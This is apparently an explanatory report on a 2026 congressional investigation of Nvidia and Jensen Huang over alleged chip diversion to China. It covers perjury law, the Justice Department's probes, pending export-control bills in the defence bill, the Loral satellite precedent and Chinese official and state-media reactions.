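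Nvidia can probably keep the interview notes from Joon Kim's review for the board confidential, but not the underlying facts. If the company gives Kim's findings to prosecutors to win their goodwill, most federal courts would no longer let it withhold the same material from others.

The Fifth Amendment gives individuals stronger protection by letting a witness refuse to give Congress an answer that could help convict him. The refusal is not an admission of guilt. Companies lack this right, so Nvidia cannot use it to withhold business records. Huang and Teter answered questions in December, but they could probably still invoke the right at a later hearing.

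A committee can overcome a Fifth Amendment refusal by granting immunity, which requires a two-thirds vote of its members and notice to the attorney general. Prosecutors then can't use the testimony, or anything they learn from it, against the witness. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, Congress gave immunity to Oliver North, a White House aide, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. Committees investigating Nvidia would run the same risk if they gave immunity to someone prosecutors wanted to charge over Megaspeed.

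### The Justice Department's investigations

Bloomberg first reported the Justice Department's subpoenas to Nvidia. Sources then told Reuters and ABC that the company was only a witness (AsiaOne, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*, 2026; ABC News, *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026). ABC's sources added on 2 December that the subpoenas had arrived "in recent weeks".

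Bloomberg reported that prosecutors wanted information on Megaspeed and on the alleged diversion of products from the American server maker Super Micro Computer. Super Micro says Megaspeed has never been its customer, so these may be separate smuggling routes. Blanche said the Justice Department had charged 17 defendants with export violations in 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *Blanche Says DOJ Has No Evidence Nvidia or Jensen Huang Broke Laws*).

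A witness is in a better position than a target, which the department defines as someone prosecutors have substantial evidence against and expect to charge. But a witness can become a target if the evidence changes.

Blanche gave several television interviews on 6 December. He told ABC that when Trump said the department had "exonerated" Huang, Trump was answering whether it had evidence of a crime, and that it had none (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). He told CBS that the department would "reassess" if it learned more and would charge anyone at Nvidia who turned out to have committed a crime (Ma, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*, 2026). He also warned against assuming that Alice Huang was a spy, saying "I don't even know that she is" (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026).

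The statement that there is no evidence deserves some weight, because prosecutors have Nvidia's documents and have been looking at its customers for some time. It would deserve more if they had been investigating Huang, but the Justice Department had not formally done so before Trump pushed for his return, according to Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). Blanche relied instead on the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which had produced no evidence that Huang knowingly sent sensitive technology to China or acted as a Chinese agent, but that is not enough to call him "exonerated".

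The criminal cases make Congress's work harder but don't stop it. In *Sinclair v. United States* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt conviction of oil magnate Harry Sinclair, who had refused to answer senators partly because the same matters were before the courts. The Justice Department usually refuses to share files from open investigations. Grand jury secrecy binds prosecutors but generally not witnesses, so a committee can ask Nvidia for the same business records the company gave the grand jury.

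### What a perjury case would require

*6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) reports that senators accused Huang of lying and that he replied, "I made statements that were truthful". To convict a witness of perjury, prosecutors must prove that he made a false statement under oath, that it mattered to the inquiry, and that he did not believe it at the time. A separate law on false statements covers congressional investigations and does not require an oath. Each offence carries up to five years in prison.

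The leading case on evasive answers is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company was bankrupt, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction. It held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness means it to mislead, because the questioner is responsible for noticing the gap and asking again.

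In his prepared Senate statement, Huang used the words "It is my belief" to introduce his assurance that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to customers it believed were sending them on to China. If Huang did not know that someone at Nvidia had suspected a customer, proof of that suspicion would not make his sentence false. *Bronston* would protect the sentence if it was literally true, however much it left out.

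But *Bronston* does not protect a false statement about one's own beliefs, so "It is my belief" would be a lie if Huang did not hold the belief he described. Prosecutors would need evidence of what he believed, such as a message saying he thought a customer was diverting chips and approved the sale anyway. No such message is public. Senators could narrow the question by asking whose beliefs he meant by "NVIDIA" and what each of those people had told him.

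Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, found that Huang's House and Senate statements differed on Megaspeed. On 1 December he wrote to the House that, "to the best of my knowledge", Megaspeed had not sent chips on to China. Two days later he wrote to the Senate only that he had not believed it was doing so. The Senate statement also dropped an assurance that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws. Mast said the change on Megaspeed stood out to him. A careful lawyer would advise such a change after 12 hours of difficult questions, so it is weak evidence that the first statement was a lie.

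In the House, Jensen Huang said he did "not believe" he had ever given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information, but he later said in the Senate that he "never" had. The Senate statement is firmer and easier to disprove, because a single confidential document sent to her could show it was wrong. Prosecutors would still have to prove that he remembered sending it and understood that it was confidential.

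They could not make a case just by showing that the two statements conflict. Federal law comes close to allowing that for testimony in court or before a grand jury, but not for testimony to Congress.

Answers such as "I do not recall" are harder still to prosecute. Falsely claiming to have forgotten something can be perjury, but a record of the event doesn't prove that the witness remembered it. If Huang's file showed that he held a security clearance, for example, that would not prove he remembered it on 1 December. A message from late November in which he discussed the clearance would be much better evidence. Committees also tell witnesses that such answers are acceptable. In the House January 6th Committee's *Deposition of Charles Kirk* (2022), staff asked Kirk, a conservative activist, to answer to the best of his recollection and told him that he could say so if he did not know an answer.

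Successful prosecutions for lying to Congress have usually relied on documents. Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying about how long he had pursued a Trump Tower project in Moscow. His emails contradicted his account. In 2019 a jury convicted Roger Stone, a political adviser to Trump, largely because of his own texts and emails. A jury acquitted the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens in 2012, in a case that depended heavily on another man's word about steroid injections. Huang's habit of deleting messages could therefore make a case against him harder to bring, but it would also deprive him of records that might support his account.

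The Justice Department would decide whether to charge Huang with perjury. When an interviewer asked Blanche whether Huang had broken any laws, Blanche said, "Not based on watching the hearing," according to Faisal. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring such a case, so the next administration, which takes office in January 2029, could charge Huang until December 2031, unless Trump had pardoned him.

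## Could the inquiry lead to new export control laws?

Congress will probably tighten the law on AI chip exports before it finishes investigating Nvidia. Congressional leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which they want to pass in December. One would stop sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Another would require location or inventory checks on chips sent abroad. The third would restrict China's access to chipmaking machines.

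Members of Congress wrote all three bills before the public had heard of Alice Huang. In July, the Senate was already planning to add them to its defence bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The scandal has made the bills harder to oppose. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he saw a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026).

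Tim Scott first publicly backed the bills on the morning of Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to a Bloomberg report retold in Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

When Mast and Moolenaar released Huang's House transcript the next day, they wrote that Congress "must act to pass export control legislation before the end of the year", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They have reason to hurry, because bills that have not become law by 3 January will lapse.

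| Bill | Lead sponsors | Progress on its own | Place in the 2026 defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Brian Mast, Jim Banks | House committee approved it | Agreed, with changes |
| Chip Security Act | Bill Huizenga, Tom Cotton | House committee approved it, 42–0 | Agreed |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts | No vote in the full House or Senate | Agreed, with changes |
| Remote Access Security Act | Mike Lawler | House passed it, 369–22 | Related language in the AI OVERWATCH Act |
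| GAIN AI Act | Jim Banks | Senate passed it in the 2025 defence bill, but negotiators removed it | A related condition in the AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced |

### Congressional review and the Blackwell ban

The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit BIS's freedom to license chip sales to China. Mast introduced it in December 2025 as the administration moved to approve H200 sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Banks introduced a Senate version in April 2026, with Cotton, Ricketts, Warren and two other Democrats as cosponsors.

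In June Mast proposed adding his version to the House defence bill. His text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require BIS to refuse every licence to send "restricted" chips to a company that is based, or has its ultimate parent, in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia.

A chip is restricted if its total processing performance is 21,000 or more, the same cut-off as in BIS's January rule. Blackwell data centre chips are well above this, while the H200 is at about 15,800. But for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the threshold drops to 4,800. That would make it much harder for Nvidia to design slower chips for China that comply with American rules, as it has done repeatedly.

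BIS could still license the H200, but only after sending Congress the application and the proposed licence and waiting 30 days. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists what BIS would have to disclose, including the buyer, the quantity and the conditions. BIS would also have to certify that the government has no information suggesting the buyer supports China's military or intelligence services, and that the sale would not hurt America's lead in installed computing power. Any large sale to China narrows that lead a little, so a strict official could refuse almost every application on that ground alone.

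Under Mast's text, Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution during the 30 days. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tougher policy on China, supports the bill partly because Congress has used the same process for arms sales since 1976. However, a president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with one. In 2019 it passed three against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

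The review would probably be more useful as a source of information. BIS would have to notify House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, which Meeks and Warren are in line to chair. Both support the idea. Warren cosponsored the Senate bill, and FastDemocracy's *AI OVERWATCH Act* lists Meeks as a cosponsor of Mast's bill. If the law had applied a year earlier, the two committees would have seen the names of the alleged "cutout" companies before BIS approved their licences.

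Negotiators appear to have weakened the Blackwell ban. Mast's June text had no end date, but Faisal reports that the agreed version lasts at least 18 months. It is unclear whether negotiators kept a clause cancelling every existing licence for China, which would end the H200 allowances held by ByteDance and Tencent. According to the chairmen's caption (page 238), Huang told the House on 1 December that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America.

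The act would have done little about Megaspeed. If the company's ultimate parent is Chinese, it already needed a licence for these chips, and the failure was in enforcement. If its parent is not Chinese, Nvidia could sell to it in Singapore without notifying Congress, and a smuggler would then ignore the licence rules.

### Location checks

The Chip Security Act fits the Megaspeed case better because it deals with chips after a lawful sale. It would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location, and to tell the government if they learned of diversion or tampering. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of Senate Armed Services, agreed to put Cotton's version in the defence bill, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

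One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. Suppose a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends a signal to a chip that should be in the same city, and the reply arrives 5 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so at 2.5 milliseconds each way the chip can be no more than 750 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

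A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is where it should be. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because network congestion also causes delays. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, so the exporter would have to treat a long gap in replies as a reason to visit.

Commerce might not choose this method. The version that House Foreign Affairs approved in March also accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories", according to the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* by Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience. Rehman objects that a company with notice of an inspection can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. That is a serious weakness, since Huang testified that Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's on-site staff look inside some boxes.

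Automatic checks on every chip would have had a good chance of exposing smuggling from Megaspeed. They would also have caught someone moving chips in small lots, which Teter indicated he might have overlooked. But they could not have shown who was using the chips over a network.

Timing is another limitation. The House committee's text gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, which applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. Most of the hardware already in Southeast Asia would therefore go unchecked unless its owners moved it and followed the rules.

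Industry groups want location checks kept out of the defence bill. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter to congressional leaders on 3 September. It argued that foreign customers would distrust American technology if the US government even appeared to have more control over it, Roll Call reported. Anthropic did not join the industry's lobbying against the bills.

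Some evidence supports the industry's concern. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Other governments might also dislike Washington being able to locate their computers.

Nvidia has since made this argument harder to sustain. On 30 November it said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign companies that rent out AI computing power, according to Faisal. The software can track chips so that US officials can audit them. If foreign customers accept that, they may also accept a legal requirement. But Nvidia can change its own policy whenever it likes, and a smuggler may find it easier to disable software than a check built into the chip.

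### Remote access

In his opening statement on 3 December, Scott complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Neither licensing reviews nor location checks would stop this remote use on their own.

The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require a licence to use a controlled chip remotely from another country, much as it can now require one to ship a chip abroad. Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House passed it in January 2026. It is not one of the three bills that Scott approved, but Faisal reports that the agreed AI OVERWATCH Act includes language on remote access backed by Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

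If the deposits from Alibaba's unit paid for computing time, a remote access rule could have let Commerce require Megaspeed to apply for a licence before selling that time.

But Lawler's bill only gives Commerce the power to write such a rule. Congress would be relying on the same department that took so long to blacklist Megaspeed. Enforcement would also depend on data centre owners knowing who their customers are, and a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered in another country.

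Chinese companies seem to take the threat of tighter export controls seriously. Reuters reported in November that Chinese AI developers were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad because they feared Washington would tighten the rules, according to The Korea Times. If they sign long contracts before a law passes, Congress will have to decide whether to let those contracts run their full term.

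### Chipmaking equipment

The MATCH Act concerns the equipment that Chinese factories need to make their own chips, so it would not have affected Megaspeed. Much of that equipment comes from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their export controls into line with American ones. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' equipment.

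Ricketts introduced the bill with Schumer, the Republican Jim Risch and Andy Kim. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Faisal reports that negotiators made one concession to equipment makers. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the agreed text would allow it with US permission.

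The bill belongs in the package because it addresses one of the main arguments for selling chips to China, that a ban encourages Chinese companies to make their own. Limiting their access to chipmaking equipment would make that harder, but it would risk a dispute with two allies whose cooperation the controls depend on.

### Nvidia's lobbying

Nvidia defeated a similar effort a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act, which Banks sponsored, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling any to China. The Senate included it in its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators removed it that December after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

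Nvidia argued that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, so the bill addressed a nonexistent problem. Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act, including FDD Action, reply that demand for advanced chips is so high that American firms could end up waiting behind Chinese ones. BIS has since accepted part of their case in a January rule under which Chinese orders may not delay American ones, though BIS could drop that condition more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

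On 3 December, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, the GAIN AI Act, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal.

The $5 million figure is hard to check. Federal disclosure forms show what a company spends on lobbying each quarter and which issues it lobbied on, but they don't divide the money by bill. Nvidia was also lobbying on tariffs and other export rules in 2025. Banks's description of the campaign's aim is better supported, because Nvidia opposed the bill openly.

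Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration in September 2026 to remove or soften the chip provisions in the new defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Mills writes for a small AI news site, but the report is consistent with the industry letter sent that month.

Nvidia's lobbying may now be working against it. In the strongly critical commentary *Congress Roasts Jensen Huang*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that senators were angry partly because Huang had spent years berating and pressuring Congress and its staff over chip sales. That would help explain why Banks used part of his time at a hearing about smuggling to complain about a bill that had failed the year before. It would also be hard for Nvidia to send its chief executive to lobby senators who are accusing him of lying.

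### The lame-duck timetable

The defence bill, formally the National Defense Authorization Act, sets policy for the armed forces and authorises their spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members often attach proposals to it that might not get a vote on their own. This year's bill has had more trouble than most.

The House passed its version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, the same reason Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). The bill then had to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

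House and Senate negotiators expected to publish a compromise text within days of Scott's endorsement. Both chambers must then pass identical versions, and the Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate. The chip bills may help reach that number, because Schumer and Warren held a news conference in September to demand votes on them.

A dispute over voting rules could still hold up the bill. According to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), the House version includes the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter voter identification rules. Senate Republican leaders have said they lack the votes for it, so negotiators will almost certainly have to drop it. Before the election, Trump said he would not sign any other legislation until Congress sent him that act.

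Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects Trump to sign the defence bill anyway. He told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants more defence spending and money for the war, so he will have to accept almost anything in the bill. West is probably right, but he slightly overstates his case, because the defence bill only authorises spending and separate bills provide the money. Trump also vetoed an earlier defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies. Both chambers overrode him with more than two-thirds of the vote.

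Congress may not have time to override a veto. The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If this one reaches him after 22 December, those ten days will run past the end of the current Congress, and he could block the bill by leaving it unsigned, with no chance of an override.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. He expects a bargain in which Trump gets Huang back at Nvidia and Congress gets more control over chip exports. He spoke before Scott's endorsement became widely known. That endorsement removed an obstacle, so the odds now look somewhat better. But Trump already has Huang back, so he has less reason to offer Congress anything in return.

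If the defence bill fails or the chip measures are dropped from it, their sponsors would have to introduce new bills from January and win new votes in committee and on the floor. The House's 369 votes for the Remote Access Security Act would no longer count. Unpassed bills lapse in the Senate too, although it treats itself as a continuing body when it enforces subpoenas.

Warren and Meeks could move new bills through their committees quickly, but the bills would still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. The next defence bill might not pass until December 2027, by which time the Nvidia scandal may put much less pressure on Congress to act.

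### What happened after the satellite inquiry

Congress has previously used a defence bill to tighten export controls during an investigation. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed soon after launch. Loral led a review of the accident and sent the findings to China without a government licence. The review included engineers from Hughes, another American satellite maker, which had already helped Chinese engineers investigate an earlier launch failure. The concern was that advice on making a rocket more reliable could also improve a missile.

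The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation. In February 1998 President Clinton nevertheless let Loral export another satellite to China, and newspapers reported that the company's chairman was a major donor to the Democratic Party. The House voted 409 to 10 that June to create a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican.

In October 1998 Clinton signed a defence bill that moved control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department, though he objected to the change. Cox's committee did not finish its classified report until January 1999, and a public version followed in May. The report concluded that both companies had given China technical information without the required licences.

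The penalties took much longer. Loral settled for $20 million in January 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in March 2003. Neither Loral nor Hughes faced criminal charges.

The 1998 law is also an example of the harm that hastily written controls can do. It applied to satellites sold to allies as well as to China, and European manufacturers began advertising satellites free of controlled American parts. American companies blamed the law for lost sales, though they would have lost some of those sales to competitors anyway. In another defence bill, signed in January 2013, Congress let the president move most commercial satellites back under the Commerce Department's control.

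The Loral case differs from Nvidia's in several ways. Investigators could show what Loral's engineers had sent to China because the company had a copy of the report. In the Megaspeed case, the suspected smugglers are customers, and no public evidence shows that Nvidia knew of any diversion when it made a sale. A satellite is also a single large object with one buyer, so an official can follow it to the launch pad. Nvidia's chips are much harder to track, and moving export licensing to another department would not help officials find them.

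In 1998, a Republican Congress was investigating a Democratic administration. That is politically closer to January 2027 than to December 2026, because Republicans currently control both Congress and the White House. This makes it more striking that Republican chairmen are pressing for these bills now.

None of the pending bills would punish past sales, so any penalty over Megaspeed would have to come under existing law, which allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. If the government proved Nvidia liable for violations covering 1% of the $13.3 billion in Megaspeed's records, the maximum fine would be $266 million, about five times what Loral, Hughes and Boeing paid in total.

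## How has China reacted?

The Chinese government has said little about Jensen Huang's testimony. Its spokespeople dismissed the talk of a Chinese spy and condemned American export controls, but when reporters raised the testimony, the spokespeople did not discuss whether Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. State media were much more outspoken and called the Senate hearing a political witch hunt. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, mainly because of a US rule issued two weeks before Huang testified.

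### What the ministries said

On 9 November, the day after Huang admitted the affair, reporters asked the foreign ministry about Nvidia. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman, called the talk of a "Chinese spy" a groundless smear (王, 2026, *外交部回应涉英伟达相关问题*). His denial is weak evidence about Alice Huang, because Beijing would presumably deny a real operation too.

Chinese officials had more to say about a rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November. The department cited a high risk of diversion to China and required licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule also requires licences in some cases where data centres abroad rent computing power to Chinese companies. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent would need a licence to buy the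 chips, and might need another to rent them to a developer in Shenzhen.

Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its laws to business between other countries. The commerce ministry went further and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But the ministry did not specify the countermeasures, and it asked for talks in the same statement. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that Xi and Trump were due to meet within days, which gave Beijing a reason to avoid committing itself.

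Apart from the threat, most of this language was old. In June, five months before the public heard of Alice Huang, the commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and destabilising chip supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

On 3 December, a reporter asked Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, directly about smuggling, citing American lawmakers' claims that Huang had acknowledged shipments of Nvidia chips to China. She replied that she was not familiar with the specifics and that China's position on US chip controls was consistent, according to Global Times.

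At a press conference on December 4, 2026, Reuters asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about Huang's statements to senators that the Chinese Communist Party threatened US national security and that American companies should be able to keep selling older chips to China. Reuters also asked whether Huang's remarks would change how China treated Nvidia. Guo said that China opposed drawing ideological lines and turning trade and technology into political and security issues. He did not mention Huang or answer the question about Nvidia's business. The ministry's transcript, *2026年12月4日外交部发言人郭嘉昆主持例行记者会* (2026), appears on the Chinese military's news site, 中国军网.

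A New York Times article, republished as *China reacts to Jensen Huang’s congressional grilling* (2026), presented this as Chinese officials taking issue with Huang's testimony. Guo may have meant that, but his answer would fit the senators' questions just as well. Asked next about a Chinese-sponsored UN resolution on the peaceful use of technology, he was blunter, criticising countries that abuse export controls to build a technological "iron curtain".

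Neither spokesperson took these opportunities to deny the smuggling. Beijing considers the American controls illegitimate, so it has little reason to discuss whether Chinese buyers obeyed them. The spokespeople may also have suspected that the smuggling had happened, but Beijing's position is the simpler explanation.

For Congress, the practical result is that it can expect no help from China in tracing the chips.

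### The witch hunt claim

The state-controlled newspaper Global Times published the fullest Chinese commentary, in three articles on 23 November, 3 December and 4 December. All the scholars it quoted broadly supported its line, so their agreement is weak evidence for it, though some of their arguments fit the record better than others.

*Absurd questions, political witch hunt* (Liu, 4 December 2026) quoted Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Shen compared the Senate hearing to the McCarthy era of the 1950s, when congressional committees questioned Americans about suspected communist sympathies. He said that senators had treated allegations as facts and that there was no evidence that Huang had illegally harmed national security.

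Shen is right that no such evidence is public. Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, has said much the same, and Warren's accusation that Huang "repeatedly lied" went beyond the evidence. Some of the questions had little to do with chips. Senator John Kennedy, who found Huang's answers about the affair naive, asked him whether Elvis was still alive. Jim Banks asked whether he agreed with the US government that China had committed genocide in Xinjiang. Huang said that he had read about the issue but had not witnessed the alleged abuses, and that it was for the government to judge.

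Before the Senate hearing began, Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that the questioning of Huang was a test of political loyalty and could intimidate other American technology companies. Banks's question about Xinjiang is the best support for this complaint, because Huang's opinion on the subject could not help senators find a missing server.

But most of the inquiry concerns sales records, site visits and the conduct of officials, which are ordinary subjects for congressional oversight. The comparison with McCarthyism also does not fit Huang's case. He got his job back after eleven days with the president's help, while many witnesses in the 1950s lost their jobs and could not find new ones.

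Shen also said that Nvidia's board had already investigated the affair and resolved it as a private matter. That is wrong, or at least premature, because the board's outside review of possible foreign intelligence efforts was unfinished when the directors reinstated Huang.

### The racial profiling claim

According to Shen, the affair became an espionage case because Alice Huang was of Chinese descent. Ren Yi, a popular blogger who writes as Chairman Rabbit, applied the argument to Jensen Huang, who was born in Taiwan and is an American citizen. "This is Washington putting a Chinese person on trial," he wrote, according to *China reacts to Jensen Huang’s congressional grilling*.

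The origins of the Megaspeed investigation count against this, since the Commerce Department says its own monitoring prompted it in 2024, long before the affair became public. Congress would also be interested in a chief executive's secret relationship with the head of a customer under investigation, whatever her ancestry. Senators are pursuing Howard Lutnick, who is not of Chinese descent, over the same events.

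The suspicion that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence is harder to assess because US officials have not published their evidence. Outsiders can't tell how much of it concerns what she did rather than her background or contacts.

Chinese commentators can also cite real cases. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding links to China, then dropped the case a year later. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, the programme behind such cases, in 2022, partly because of complaints that it encouraged bias. Tom Cotton, now one of the senators pressing the Megaspeed case, repeatedly asked TikTok's Singaporean chief executive in 2024 about ties to the Chinese Communist Party. These cases help explain why Chinese audiences were receptive to the accusation of racial bias, though they do not show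 that race explains the Nvidia inquiry.

### The claim that the scandal is a pretext

In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (23 November 2026), Chinese experts said that Washington had wanted tighter chip controls long before Huang resigned and was using the scandal to get them. Chen Jing, vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, went further on 3 December, calling the hearings and the push to add chip measures to the defence bill "a coordinated move".

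Chen has the chronology mostly right. The three chip bills are older than the scandal, and their supporters clearly saw that the hearings could help pass them.

"Coordinated" is too strong if it describes Washington as a whole. Trump allowed H200 sales and pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back, and Lutnick tried to avoid testifying. The committees were also investigating parts of the government that Chen treats as their partners.

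Huo Jianguo, a former president of a Chinese trade research academy, described US policy more realistically. He told Global Times that Washington "eases [its controls] for a while, then revokes the licenses". The US has repeatedly reversed its policy, although Nvidia has not said that revoked licences were why it stopped shipping H200s.

Another scholar, Xiang Ligang, who runs a technology institute in Beijing, attributed the board's refusal to reinstate Huang to pressure from the US government. The article was out of date the day it appeared, when news broke of Huang's return, which Trump had personally demanded.

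### What state media left out about smuggling

Liu wrote that Huang had "again stressed" that he did not believe Nvidia chips were diverted to China. This is false, because Huang admitted at the same hearing that smuggling was taking place.

To support the claim, the article quotes the narrow sentence about Nvidia's own sales from Huang's prepared statement. Xinhua's short, neutral *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026) uses the same sentence, along with Huang's denial that he had given Alice Huang confidential information. It also omits his admission.

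The admission was widely reported, so Global Times left it out by choice. *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan* (2026), an Indonesian news agency report in Jawa Pos, put it directly after Guo's answer at the foreign ministry. Global Times did not hide the subject altogether, since it had mentioned the Justice Department's smuggling investigations a day earlier.

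Chinese outlets gave more attention to Elizabeth Warren's mispronunciation of Alibaba as "Ali-Abba". Qiao Lujing, a journalist at Beijing's state broadcaster, said that politicians who could not pronounce "Alibaba" were deciding Nvidia's fate. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that many American politicians understood little about China.

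Warren's mistake is embarrassing, but it has no bearing on why senators are interested in Alibaba, whose unit's deposits with Megaspeed remain unexplained.

### The shift to Chinese chips

Global Times also predicted that American pressure would speed up the replacement of Nvidia's chips. This claim has the best support, though the evidence comes from company budgets, not the hearings.

On 2 December Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers. The report, which AsiaOne carried as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), relied on four unnamed people, and none of the companies commented.

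| Company | Amount it may move | Likely Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Up to half of its Nvidia budget | Huawei, and Enflame, which Tencent backs |
| Alibaba | Undecided | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Undecided | Its own chips, Huawei and Cambricon |

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. If half of that went to Chinese suppliers instead, they would gain at least 15 billion yuan from one customer. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas. All three companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the November rule before they settle the amounts.

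The sources linked the change to that rule, which threatens the rented computing in Southeast Asia that Chinese developers use to train their best models. Reuters also mentioned increased American scrutiny of Nvidia's China business, so the congressional inquiry may have made the companies more cautious, but Reuters did not attribute the shift to Huang's testimony. On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Some of the shift began earlier, since Huawei was already Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier in 2026.

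Chinese chipmakers may struggle to meet the extra demand. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding production. The American rules also make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories run by Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC has suspended some of these designers' advanced orders and steered the designers towards much older manufacturing processes.

Chinese cloud companies may leave unspent some of the money they divert from Nvidia. Three of Reuters' sources expected the companies' total AI investment to slow, and Alibaba's chief executive said on 19 November that Alibaba might lower its long-term target for data centre capacity.

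How well Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's depends on the task. Running a finished model, known as inference, can often be split among separate groups of chips, and buying more chips can mostly make up for slower ones. Training a large new model may require thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for months, so a weak connection or unreliable software can hold up the whole job. Chen Jing said in the 23 November article that Chinese chips could already handle many inference tasks, but that training the next generation of leading models would be a greater challenge.

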